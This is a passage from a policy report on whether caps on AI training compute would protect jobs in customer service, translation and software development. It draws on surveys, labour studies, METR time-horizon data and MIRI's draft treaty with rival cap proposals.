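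The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, and later that year said it was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700.

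In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The employees' union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant and let the workers stay.

Klarna's experience shows that an employer can automate most of its chats with models from early 2024 and need people only for the rest. Commonwealth Bank seems to have misjudged its workload, a mistake it could have made with any model. Supporters of a training cap could still argue that these reversals happened because AI fell short, and that stronger models might let employers make the same cuts permanent, which may well be true of difficult phone calls.

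Surveys suggest that most employers have been cautious. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of 275 customer service leaders in Gartner's latest survey said their organisations had cut the number of human agents because of AI. These cuts averaged 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months, or about 3.5% across the whole sample if each organisation counts equally. Of all the leaders, 7% said their organisations had already rehired people after earlier cuts, and another 11% planned to.

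Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut support staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. The same release reported an October 2025 survey in which 20% had made cuts. That share had barely changed by the later survey, although models had improved a great deal in between.

Employers can also reduce staff without dismissing anyone. In Gartner's latest survey, 45% reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business, while only 20% used forced reductions. In the 2025 survey, 63% were letting staff numbers fall as people left, and 31% had made or planned AI-related layoffs by early 2027 (Gartner, 2026). Layoff counts don't include people who would otherwise have been hired. In Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, Reid says companies using Fin "don't do layoffs". That could be accurate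 for many of them even if they end up with fewer support jobs.

Outright layoffs are also continuing. In July 2026 Uber cut 10% of its customer service team in favour of AI, as Moon (2026) reported in *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*.

Worldwide call centre employment may now be falling. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put it in October 2026 at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT, then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. That makes a general economic slowdown a less likely explanation, though it doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

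However, Rogelberg reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) that overseas call centre employment was still growing fast, and quoted the economist Torsten Slok as saying that AI was fuelling the industry's expansion. Some of the decline in rich countries could therefore be due to work moving abroad. Relocation alone can't explain a fall in the worldwide total, so it doesn't fully reconcile the two accounts.

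Employers have automated far less customer service than existing models allow. American contact centres handled 18% of web chats without a person in ContactBabel's 2026 survey, up from 6% in 2020. Fin was already resolving 51% of its conversations in 2024. The businesses that use Fin are probably better suited to automation than average, but the gap is large enough for support jobs to keep disappearing for years without stronger models.

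## Translation: what small specialised systems did to the work

Machine translation became good enough to change paid work without any general-purpose model, whereas Intercom needed GPT-4 before it could sell a reliable support agent. Google introduced a neural network for translation in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and trained it with less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By then, cruder software had probably begun to slow the growth of translators' employment.

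### How neural translation works

Google's older system translated a sentence in phrases and joined the results. Its replacement, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, was a single network that learned from pairs of matching sentences in two languages. It had three parts:

- The encoder reads the source sentence and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context.
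- The attention network decides how much weight to give each source token when choosing the next token of the translation.
- The decoder writes the translation one token at a time, using the weighted source and what it has written so far.

The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, y1 to yN:

P(translation) = P(y1 | source) × P(y2 | y1, source) × … × P(yN | y1 … yN−1, source)

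A French translation of "the bank of the river" needs *rive*, not *banque*, and attention to "river" makes *rive* more probable. The most likely first word doesn't always lead to the best sentence, so the software keeps several partial translations going and picks the one with the best overall score.

Human raters found 60% fewer errors on average in the network's translations than in the old system's. The test sentences were isolated and simple, which made them much easier to translate than a contract. The network also needed little computing power to run. In one test, a server without AI chips took about a fifth of a second per sentence.

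### How much compute it took

The research version took 96 graphics chips about nine days to train. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed roughly 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) takes a middle value of about 32 and assumes the chips ran at a third of their peak speed:

96 chips × 9 days × 86,400 seconds × 8.5 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 32 = about 7 × 10^21 FLOP

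| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^25 | Orders of magnitude below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's production system, 2016 | 7 × 10^21 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Original transformer, a 2017 research model for translation | 8 × 10^18 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024, for comparison | 3.4 × 10^24 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

OpenAI aimed for its estimate to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Even if the production run took 100 times the compute of the research version, it would have been nearly 500 times below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The estimate covers only one pair of languages, but a hundred such models would together have used less than a tenth of the threshold.

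The system was small only by today's standards. OpenAI listed it among results that used a lot of compute for their time, and it used more than twice as much as any other system on the list for which OpenAI shows its calculation. A cap set just below the largest training runs of 2016 might well have blocked it, but no threshold now in law would have.

### Translator employment in 695 areas

Llanos-Paredes and Frey examined whether translator employment in the United States grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They studied 695 local labour markets after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app, and summarised the study in VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025).

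According to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the research, the data combined a large census survey with Google searches, job adverts and wages. The notes report that translator employment grew by 0.7 percentage points less for each 1% increase in machine translation use. For example, if use rose by 10% in an area where employment would otherwise have grown by 20%, employment would grow by 13%. Frey estimates that without the increase in machine translation use, employers would have created about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023, or roughly 2,000 a year.

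Simply comparing areas could hide any damage to employment, because a city with many new immigrants might both use Google Translate heavily and hire many interpreters. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use Google Translate but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. This analysis supported the result, as did placebo tests, which check that the method doesn't find effects where there should be none.

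According to Gomes in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation software company Bureau Works, objects that Google searches don't show how companies buy translation. The objection is fair, since an agency with its own software has no reason to search for Google's. But if searches are just a noisy measure of use, the noise would normally make the effect look smaller than it is.

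A bigger problem is that translators and their clients can be in different places. If a client in New York switches to software, the job lost may be in Ohio, outside the area where the researchers measure the switch. The study also can't isolate the effect of the neural system, because its period begins with the older phrase-based software and ends a year after ChatGPT appeared.

Other evidence from before ChatGPT looks better for translators. Michigan Public (2024) cites official figures showing that US jobs for translators and interpreters grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018. That doesn't contradict the study, because employment can grow and still grow less than it would have without the software. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) is harder to reconcile with the study. Lightcast supplied the data for an OECD report which found that translation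 apps had not reduced the number of job adverts for language professionals.

More recent figures are worse. The Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that the number of US translators and interpreters has fallen markedly in five years, and that their share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak. Their typical pay is now consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. The newsletter dates the start of the slowdown to around 2010, which fits Llanos-Paredes and Frey's account but is hard to reconcile with 49.4% growth up to 2018. Perhaps much of that growth came in the first two years, or the two sources count differently.

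### Freelancers after ChatGPT

The US employment figures in the newsletter leave out freelancers, who have no long-term contracts to slow the change. Qiao and colleagues' *AI and Jobs* (2023) followed them on an online platform before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared translators with similar freelancers in construction design, whose work ChatGPT could not easily do, and measured how much further the translators' earnings fell. The estimate, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.353:

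1 − e^(−0.353) = 0.297

After ChatGPT's release, translators earned 29.7% less from translation jobs than expected from a comparison with workers in construction design. Translation also fell by 5.7 percentage points as a share of the jobs they accepted, so some may have made up part of the loss with other work. The estimate assumes that the two groups' earnings would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT, so a boom or slump in construction design would distort it.

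The Financial Times also cites the Online Labour Index, which tracks several large freelancing platforms. New translation projects on them fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. That figure has no comparison group, so it may include a general decline in online freelancing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes another study in which demand for writing and translation fell faster than the number of freelancers offering these services, so those who stayed faced more competition for less work.

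Total use of machine translation is a poor guide to its effect on translators' work, because nobody would have paid a translator for most of it. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month. That equals the output of 20 million translators, each translating 2,500 words a day for 20 days a month.

### From translating to correcting

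Many translation agencies now run texts through translation software and pay freelancers to correct the output instead of translating from scratch. This work is called machine translation post-editing. Agencies expect it to be faster and have cut their rates to match.

Petr Čermoch, who subtitles English television in Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and cut that to $1.50 for post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut per-word rates by about half.

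What this does to hourly pay depends on how much time the draft saves:

new hourly pay ÷ old hourly pay = (new rate ÷ old rate) ÷ (new time ÷ old time)

If correcting takes 60% as long as translating, halving the rate reduces hourly pay by 17%, and Čermoch's 70% cut reduces it by half. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, says careful correction is "two or three times harder" than translating, because the translator has to question the source and the draft together. The lower rate encourages people to check less carefully.

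Pay has fallen in China too. Huxiu interviewed four translators for *年轻译员的窄路* (2026). The founder of a translation company charged 350 to 500 yuan per 1,000 characters for high-end written work in 2017. Rates of 150 to 200 yuan are now common, and some agencies offer 30 or 40. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because the 2017 rates were for high-end work and the current ones are for ordinary work. The pandemic and foreign companies' retreat from China also hurt the business.

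Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, quoted an industry report in Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026). According to the report, software alone now delivers nearly 30% of translation tasks in China, and about 40% combine machine translation with post-editing. The industry's output fell in 2025, though the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of people working in translation was still growing by 0.9% a year, which suggests that there is less work for each of them.

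The change affects beginners and experienced translators differently. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing and that less skilled people are taking it on. The Chinese translators say beginners are shut out, because clients want years of experience and low-paid jobs no longer help anyone gain it. Both accounts can be true if almost anyone can get post-editing work but it doesn't lead to better work.

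### What people still do

The law protects certified translation. US immigration authorities, for example, require translators to certify in writing that a translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate it. A better model would not change that requirement, but the translator can start from a machine's draft, so the rule protects the work of checking and certifying more than the work of translating.

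Other legal and medical work probably still uses human translators mainly because mistakes can have serious consequences. The article in Huxiu names medicine as a field that still needs them. This is partly because the systems make errors, since a flawless system would need no checking, but people also prefer to have somebody to hold responsible. The experts Colliander cites warn that errors are harder to find in fluent text, so better models might not remove the need for human translators soon.

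Some of this work pays better than before. The Chinese company founder charged 3,500 yuan for a day of interpreting in 2017. She has since concentrated on medicine, and direct clients now pay her up to 8,000 for high-end work. She thinks AI still can't handle confidentiality or the unexpected turns of a live meeting. Stronger models could learn to handle the unexpected turns, but confidentiality depends on trust and, often, on where the software runs.

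Publishers keep people in literary translation by choice as well as necessity. Peng said no regular publisher prints raw machine translation, and attributed this to AI's weak grasp of deeper meaning. Kronenberg (2025), in *Are Translators Necessary?*, asks whether readers want a society that pushes people aside and erodes their skills. That objection would apply even if machines wrote beautifully, but it protects translators only while publishers and readers are willing to pay for human translation.

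### What general models added

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal's *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* provides the best evidence on how much the newer models matter. It compares the effects of Google's 2016 system and ChatGPT on the same large freelance platform. It separates regular translation from transcreation, the creative adaptation of a text for another culture. An advertising slogan that depends on a pun may need a new joke.

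| | Regular translation | Transcreation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's neural system, 2016 to 2017 | Demand fell by an economically meaningful amount | No detectable effect |
| ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023 | Demand fell by substantially more | Demand fell by a similar amount |

By 2017, specialised AI systems had begun to replace routine translation. Replacing creative translation took a general model, and by 2022 that work was no longer safe either. Freezing AI at its 2016 level would have protected some translators.

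A cap at today's thresholds would not have prevented the fall in demand, at least at first. ChatGPT launched with a version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4, the first model whose training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, became available to paying customers during the study period, so it may account for some of the later fall.

General models may also be removing the correction work that earlier systems created. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are satisfied with the machine translation. Some may be making a mistake they will notice only when a bad translation loses them a customer.

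Peng lists remaining weaknesses, including specialist vocabulary, languages with little training text, and unpredictable quality. Developers can work on specialist vocabulary without a larger model. Stasimioti (2026) reports in *DATAmundi Tests AIDA Agents on General and Terminology-Constrained Translation* that one vendor's agents improved results on texts that must use prescribed terms, though the vendor ran the tests itself. Improving rarer languages and making quality more predictable may depend more on progress in the underlying models, so translators who deal with these two problems have the most to gain from a training cap.

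## Software development: how much the strongest models matter

A cheap model is good enough for most translation, but many programmers still pay for the strongest one they can get. A change to a large program can take days, and one early mistake can ruin it, so a modest difference in ability between two models can determine whether an employer can give the work to AI.

### How long a task a model can finish

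METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses programming ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

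chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of finishing a task that takes a person about seven hours, and a 90% chance of finishing one that takes three hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

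*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

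The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

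The people whom METR times are also new to the code, as a freelancer or new employee would be. A developer who has worked on a program for years might finish a 27-hour task much sooner.

### How far open-weight models trail

METR has measured few open-weight models. The most recent in its update log, which runs to May 2026, is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its horizon was just under an hour, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. In earlier tests, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 had roughly the same autonomous abilities as frontier models from late 2024.

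An eight-month lag is much longer than the three months Epoch AI's general index showed in October 2025, but it fits the eight to ten months on private benchmarks. METR also keeps most of its tasks private, and it runs open models through outside hosts.

Newer open models have no published horizon in that log, partly because METR doesn't prioritise models behind the frontier. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, it did not remeasure models that had been far behind at release. The lag and the doubling time still allow a rough projection:

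open-weight horizon = frontier horizon × 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. If that lag also applied to METR's tasks, the model's time horizon would be about 15 hours, or about 5 hours with Kimi K2 Thinking's lag. Even a 5-hour horizon would cover much of what a developer does in a day.

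An employer could try to close the gap by running the cheaper model more than once. The forum writer louismegatron used METR's older data to calculate that Chinese models could match their American rivals with two attempts at each task and still cost less. This assumes that attempts are independent, so a model that succeeds with probability p succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 50%, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 75%.

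METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the real benefit of a second attempt is smaller. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the overall success rate from 50% to only 58%. Someone would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

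Open models are nevertheless doing real programming work. In June, Lambert (2026) argued in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Zhipu's model had crossed an important threshold. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's business so large. Some of this work is highly skilled. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

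### Two current coding tests

The Rundown AI reports that Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, passed 85% but cost ten times as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model, beat Ergo on two other coding tests, so Ergo is not the strongest open model.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a broader comparison by Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks from programs they maintain. It grades a model's change on whether those developers would accept it, and a change that fails an essential requirement scores zero.

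| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

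Kimi K3 trailed Opus 5.5 by about 10 points on the older version and by 28 on the newer one. The correct solutions in the newer version change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and the instructions leave more for the model to work out. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another part, and a careful developer would fix both.

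Developers had more time to tune their models to the older version, which may have inflated the weaker models' scores and could also explain some of the drop. Among the developers of closed models, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a large lead in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored closer to the open Kimi K3 than to Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Even the strongest models often fail on code they haven't seen before. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private programs licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting a billing system or calculating taxes. The top model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so one unusual task could change the result considerably.

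### How small gaps grow over a long task

Suppose a project takes ten steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the project about 60% of the time. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time finishes it about 20% of the time:

0.95^10 = 0.60 and 0.85^10 = 0.20

A 10-point gap on each step becomes a 40-point gap for the whole project. If each step were as hard as a task in Amazon's test, Opus 5.5 would finish all ten steps about 20% of the time and Ergo about 1%.

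Automatic tests can undo much of this. If a test catches every failed step and the model gets one more try with the same chance of success, the weaker model's rate per step rises from 85% to 97.75%. It then finishes the project 80% of the time, compared with 98% for the stronger model. Programmers often have such tests, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in this field. But a test can't catch a misunderstanding about what the customer wanted, and a model that misunderstood once may well do so again.

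The cost of checking also determines whether a cheaper model saves money. If an employer discards failures and tries again, each successful change costs this much on average:

cost = (price of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $5 with Opus 5.5 and 50 cents with Ergo. If free automatic tests do all the checking, a successful change costs $5.88 with Opus and 77 cents with Ergo. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each attempt, a successful change costs about $65 with Opus and $78 with Ergo. Opus is cheaper once the engineer spends more than about eight and a half minutes checking each attempt.

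The $5 and the engineer's wage are made-up figures, but the example shows why companies buy expensive models when cheap ones are available. The strongest models are worth their price when a person has to read the result, though cheap models suit work that software can check.

### Cursor's model built on Kimi

Cursor's agent Composer 2 shows how much a company can add to an open-weight model. Cursor announced it in March 2026 and soon afterwards confirmed that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor first trained the model on more code, then used reinforcement learning on long programming tasks in the same kind of environment its customers use.

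On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, up from 44.2% for Cursor's previous model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 61.7%, up from 47.9%. That was still well behind the 75.1% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, its leading model that month. But Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6.

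Composer 2 was therefore good enough for many customers' daily work, even though it didn't match the strongest models. Like Intercom, Cursor had an advantage that most open-model developers lack, because it could see how people used its product and which changes they accepted.

The training was much larger than in the customer service case, however. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the Kimi base. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the total would be:

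5.8 × 10^24 ÷ 0.25 = about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25, and about a quarter of California's. A training cap at the EU's level could have blocked Composer 2 whether it counted the base model and the later training together or only Cursor's part, which was about 1.7 × 10^25. Coding may be one field where a cap would restrict specialised systems as well as general ones.

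Results for SWE-2, Cognition's own coding model, also suggest that specialisation has limits. SWE-2 beat Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon on the older version of FrontierCode but scored below both on the newer one. Specialised training may work best on tasks similar to those the model has practised.

### Work that software cannot check

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that software can grade, but most jobs have neither. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is judged as a whole by people rather than by automatic tests.

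METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

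Records from inside AI companies also suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. Their horizon on this work was therefore around three hours or less, roughly a tenth of METR's 27-hour figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a larger gap at 80% reliability, with horizons projected from general benchmarks 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

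Naam's comparison uses projected horizons, not METR's measurements of these models, and AI research is harder to specify than most commercial programming. The gap still matters for jobs, because an employer who expected an agent to complete three days of work might find that it needs help several times a day.

Agents are improving at messy work too. OpenAI's figure was 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. Better models probably explain much of the increase, though OpenAI's staff may also have improved their tools and got better at choosing which tasks to give agents.

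### What has happened to young programmers

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from the Stanford preprint that Tawil cited, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By mid-2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown.

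Their 16% figure for the most exposed occupations is a decline relative to the least exposed ones. If young people's employment had grown by 10% in the least exposed occupations, for instance, it would have fallen by about 8% in the most exposed ones. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. A tax change that year also made software development more expensive for American companies, because they could no longer deduct its full cost immediately.

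The Stanford researchers dealt with part of this problem by comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of higher interest rates if they make a company hire fewer people of every kind, but not if the company cuts software projects in particular. The pattern also remained when the researchers left out technology companies and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry is a less convincing explanation for the whole result.

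*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025), another American study, compared firms instead of occupations. It counted a company as an AI adopter if the company had advertised for staff to bring generative AI into its work. Junior employment at these companies fell relative to other companies, mainly because they hired fewer junior staff, while senior employment kept growing. But companies that choose to adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

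In Denmark, by contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 1 or 2%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

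Both findings can be right. The Danish surveys mainly followed people who already had jobs, whereas the American losses fell on people looking for their first. Danish employers also faced a different economy. The Danish surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when most people were asking a chatbot questions rather than handing whole tasks to an agent.

Across the American economy, any effect was still too small to see clearly in 2025. Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change had begun before the release. A measure this broad could easily miss a fall in hiring of young programmers, who are a tiny share of all workers.

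All these figures predate the agents of 2026, so they may understate what is happening now. If AI did reduce the hiring of young programmers by mid-2025, it did so when the best models had time horizons of about two hours at most. Open-weight models have probably passed that level since, so freezing training now would not bring those jobs back.

### Which programming tasks a freeze would protect

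Suppose every developer stopped training new models today. The effect would depend on the kind of programming task:

| Kind of task | What released models can do | Likely effect of a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Small, well-specified changes with automatic tests | Open-weight and specialised models do many of them cheaply | Little or none |
| Well-specified projects of one to three days | The strongest closed models often succeed; open models succeed less often | Would keep the work expensive to automate, but not prevent it |
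| Changes to large programs with unstated requirements | The best score on FrontierCode 2.0 is below 50% | Could delay substitution, though better tools and more checking would still help |
| Projects of several weeks, or deciding what to build | No released model does this reliably | Could delay substitution for as long as the freeze lasted |

The third and fourth rows are where a freeze would matter most. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, nearly six times the longest horizon METR has measured. At the current pace, models would reach it in about nine months:

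3.6 × log2(160 ÷ 27) = 9.2 months

That applies only to tasks with checkable answers, and messier projects would presumably take longer. But it shows that a freeze might hold back a lot within a year, unlike in translation or basic customer support.

A rule that stopped only the largest training runs would protect less work from automation. Open-weight developers could continue until their models matched today's best closed models, perhaps within three to nine months. Projects that take one to three days would then also become cheap to automate.

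Neither rule would protect beginners much. Employers have traditionally given new programmers small, well-specified tasks and had someone check the results, and these are the tasks that existing models do best. A freeze would mainly protect experienced developers, who decide what to build and understand the undocumented parts of a program.

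## The strictest proposed training cap: MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty that would come close to freezing AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would also restrict post-training and AI research. Existing models could keep running, including those that now answer customers, translate documents and write code.

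### What the draft would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would apply the rules on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer must report its code, data and expected compute, use only approved techniques, and get permission from both US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
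| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |

A 10^24 FLOP training run costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's post explaining the thresholds. The cap would therefore affect many companies far too small to be covered by current laws.

The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, even if the developer would normally call it something else. So nobody could keep training an old frontier model up to the higher limit of 10^24.

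Owners would also have to move any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s to a monitored site within 120 days. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not practically break the main cap.

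The technical body could change the thresholds or make exceptions, though either the United States or China could veto its decisions. The draft mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology as possible exceptions, along with other activities that the body's director-general considers safe.

### A treaty about superintelligence

The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues mention mass unemployment only as one of several other problems that a halt would reduce. They expect the halt might have to last decades, and suggest that world leaders might want to deal with unemployment before lifting it.

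josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, describes friends who know little about AI safety but support a slowdown for reasons such as labour displacement. MIRI recognises that these people might choose a different threshold. Someone worried about job loss might want a cap so low that no new model could beat existing ones, because even a small improvement could matter to workers.

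MIRI also wants the world to have the most capable AI it can without a large increase in catastrophic risk. It hopes that the dangerous level is above today's best models, but nobody knows how much training would reach it, so MIRI recommends staying below the current frontier as a precaution. If the technical body later became confident that stronger models were safe, it could raise the cap, even if those models could do many more people's jobs.

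### Rival caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and verification. Four of them specify a training cap: MIRI's draft and the plans by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Monitoring or licence above | Effect on earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
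| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 | Would have blocked DeepSeek-V3 and the open-weight models that followed it, where their compute is known |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Would have allowed DeepSeek-V3 but blocked GPT-4 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 | Would have allowed GPT-5 and Grok 4, if the estimates of their compute are right |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 | Same as above |

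Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a way to prevent companies from building artificial general intelligence. The essay's website carries the slogan "We must not build AI to replace humans", but the essay's proposed cap on training compute is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Models trained with far less compute than that cap allows already replace people at some tasks.

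Miotti and Aguirre would also limit processing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively. These limits are so high that a company could still use AI for a great deal of paperwork. At two operations per active parameter per token, 10^19 operations a second would in theory let DeepSeek-V3 process about 135 million tokens every second.

### What would keep running

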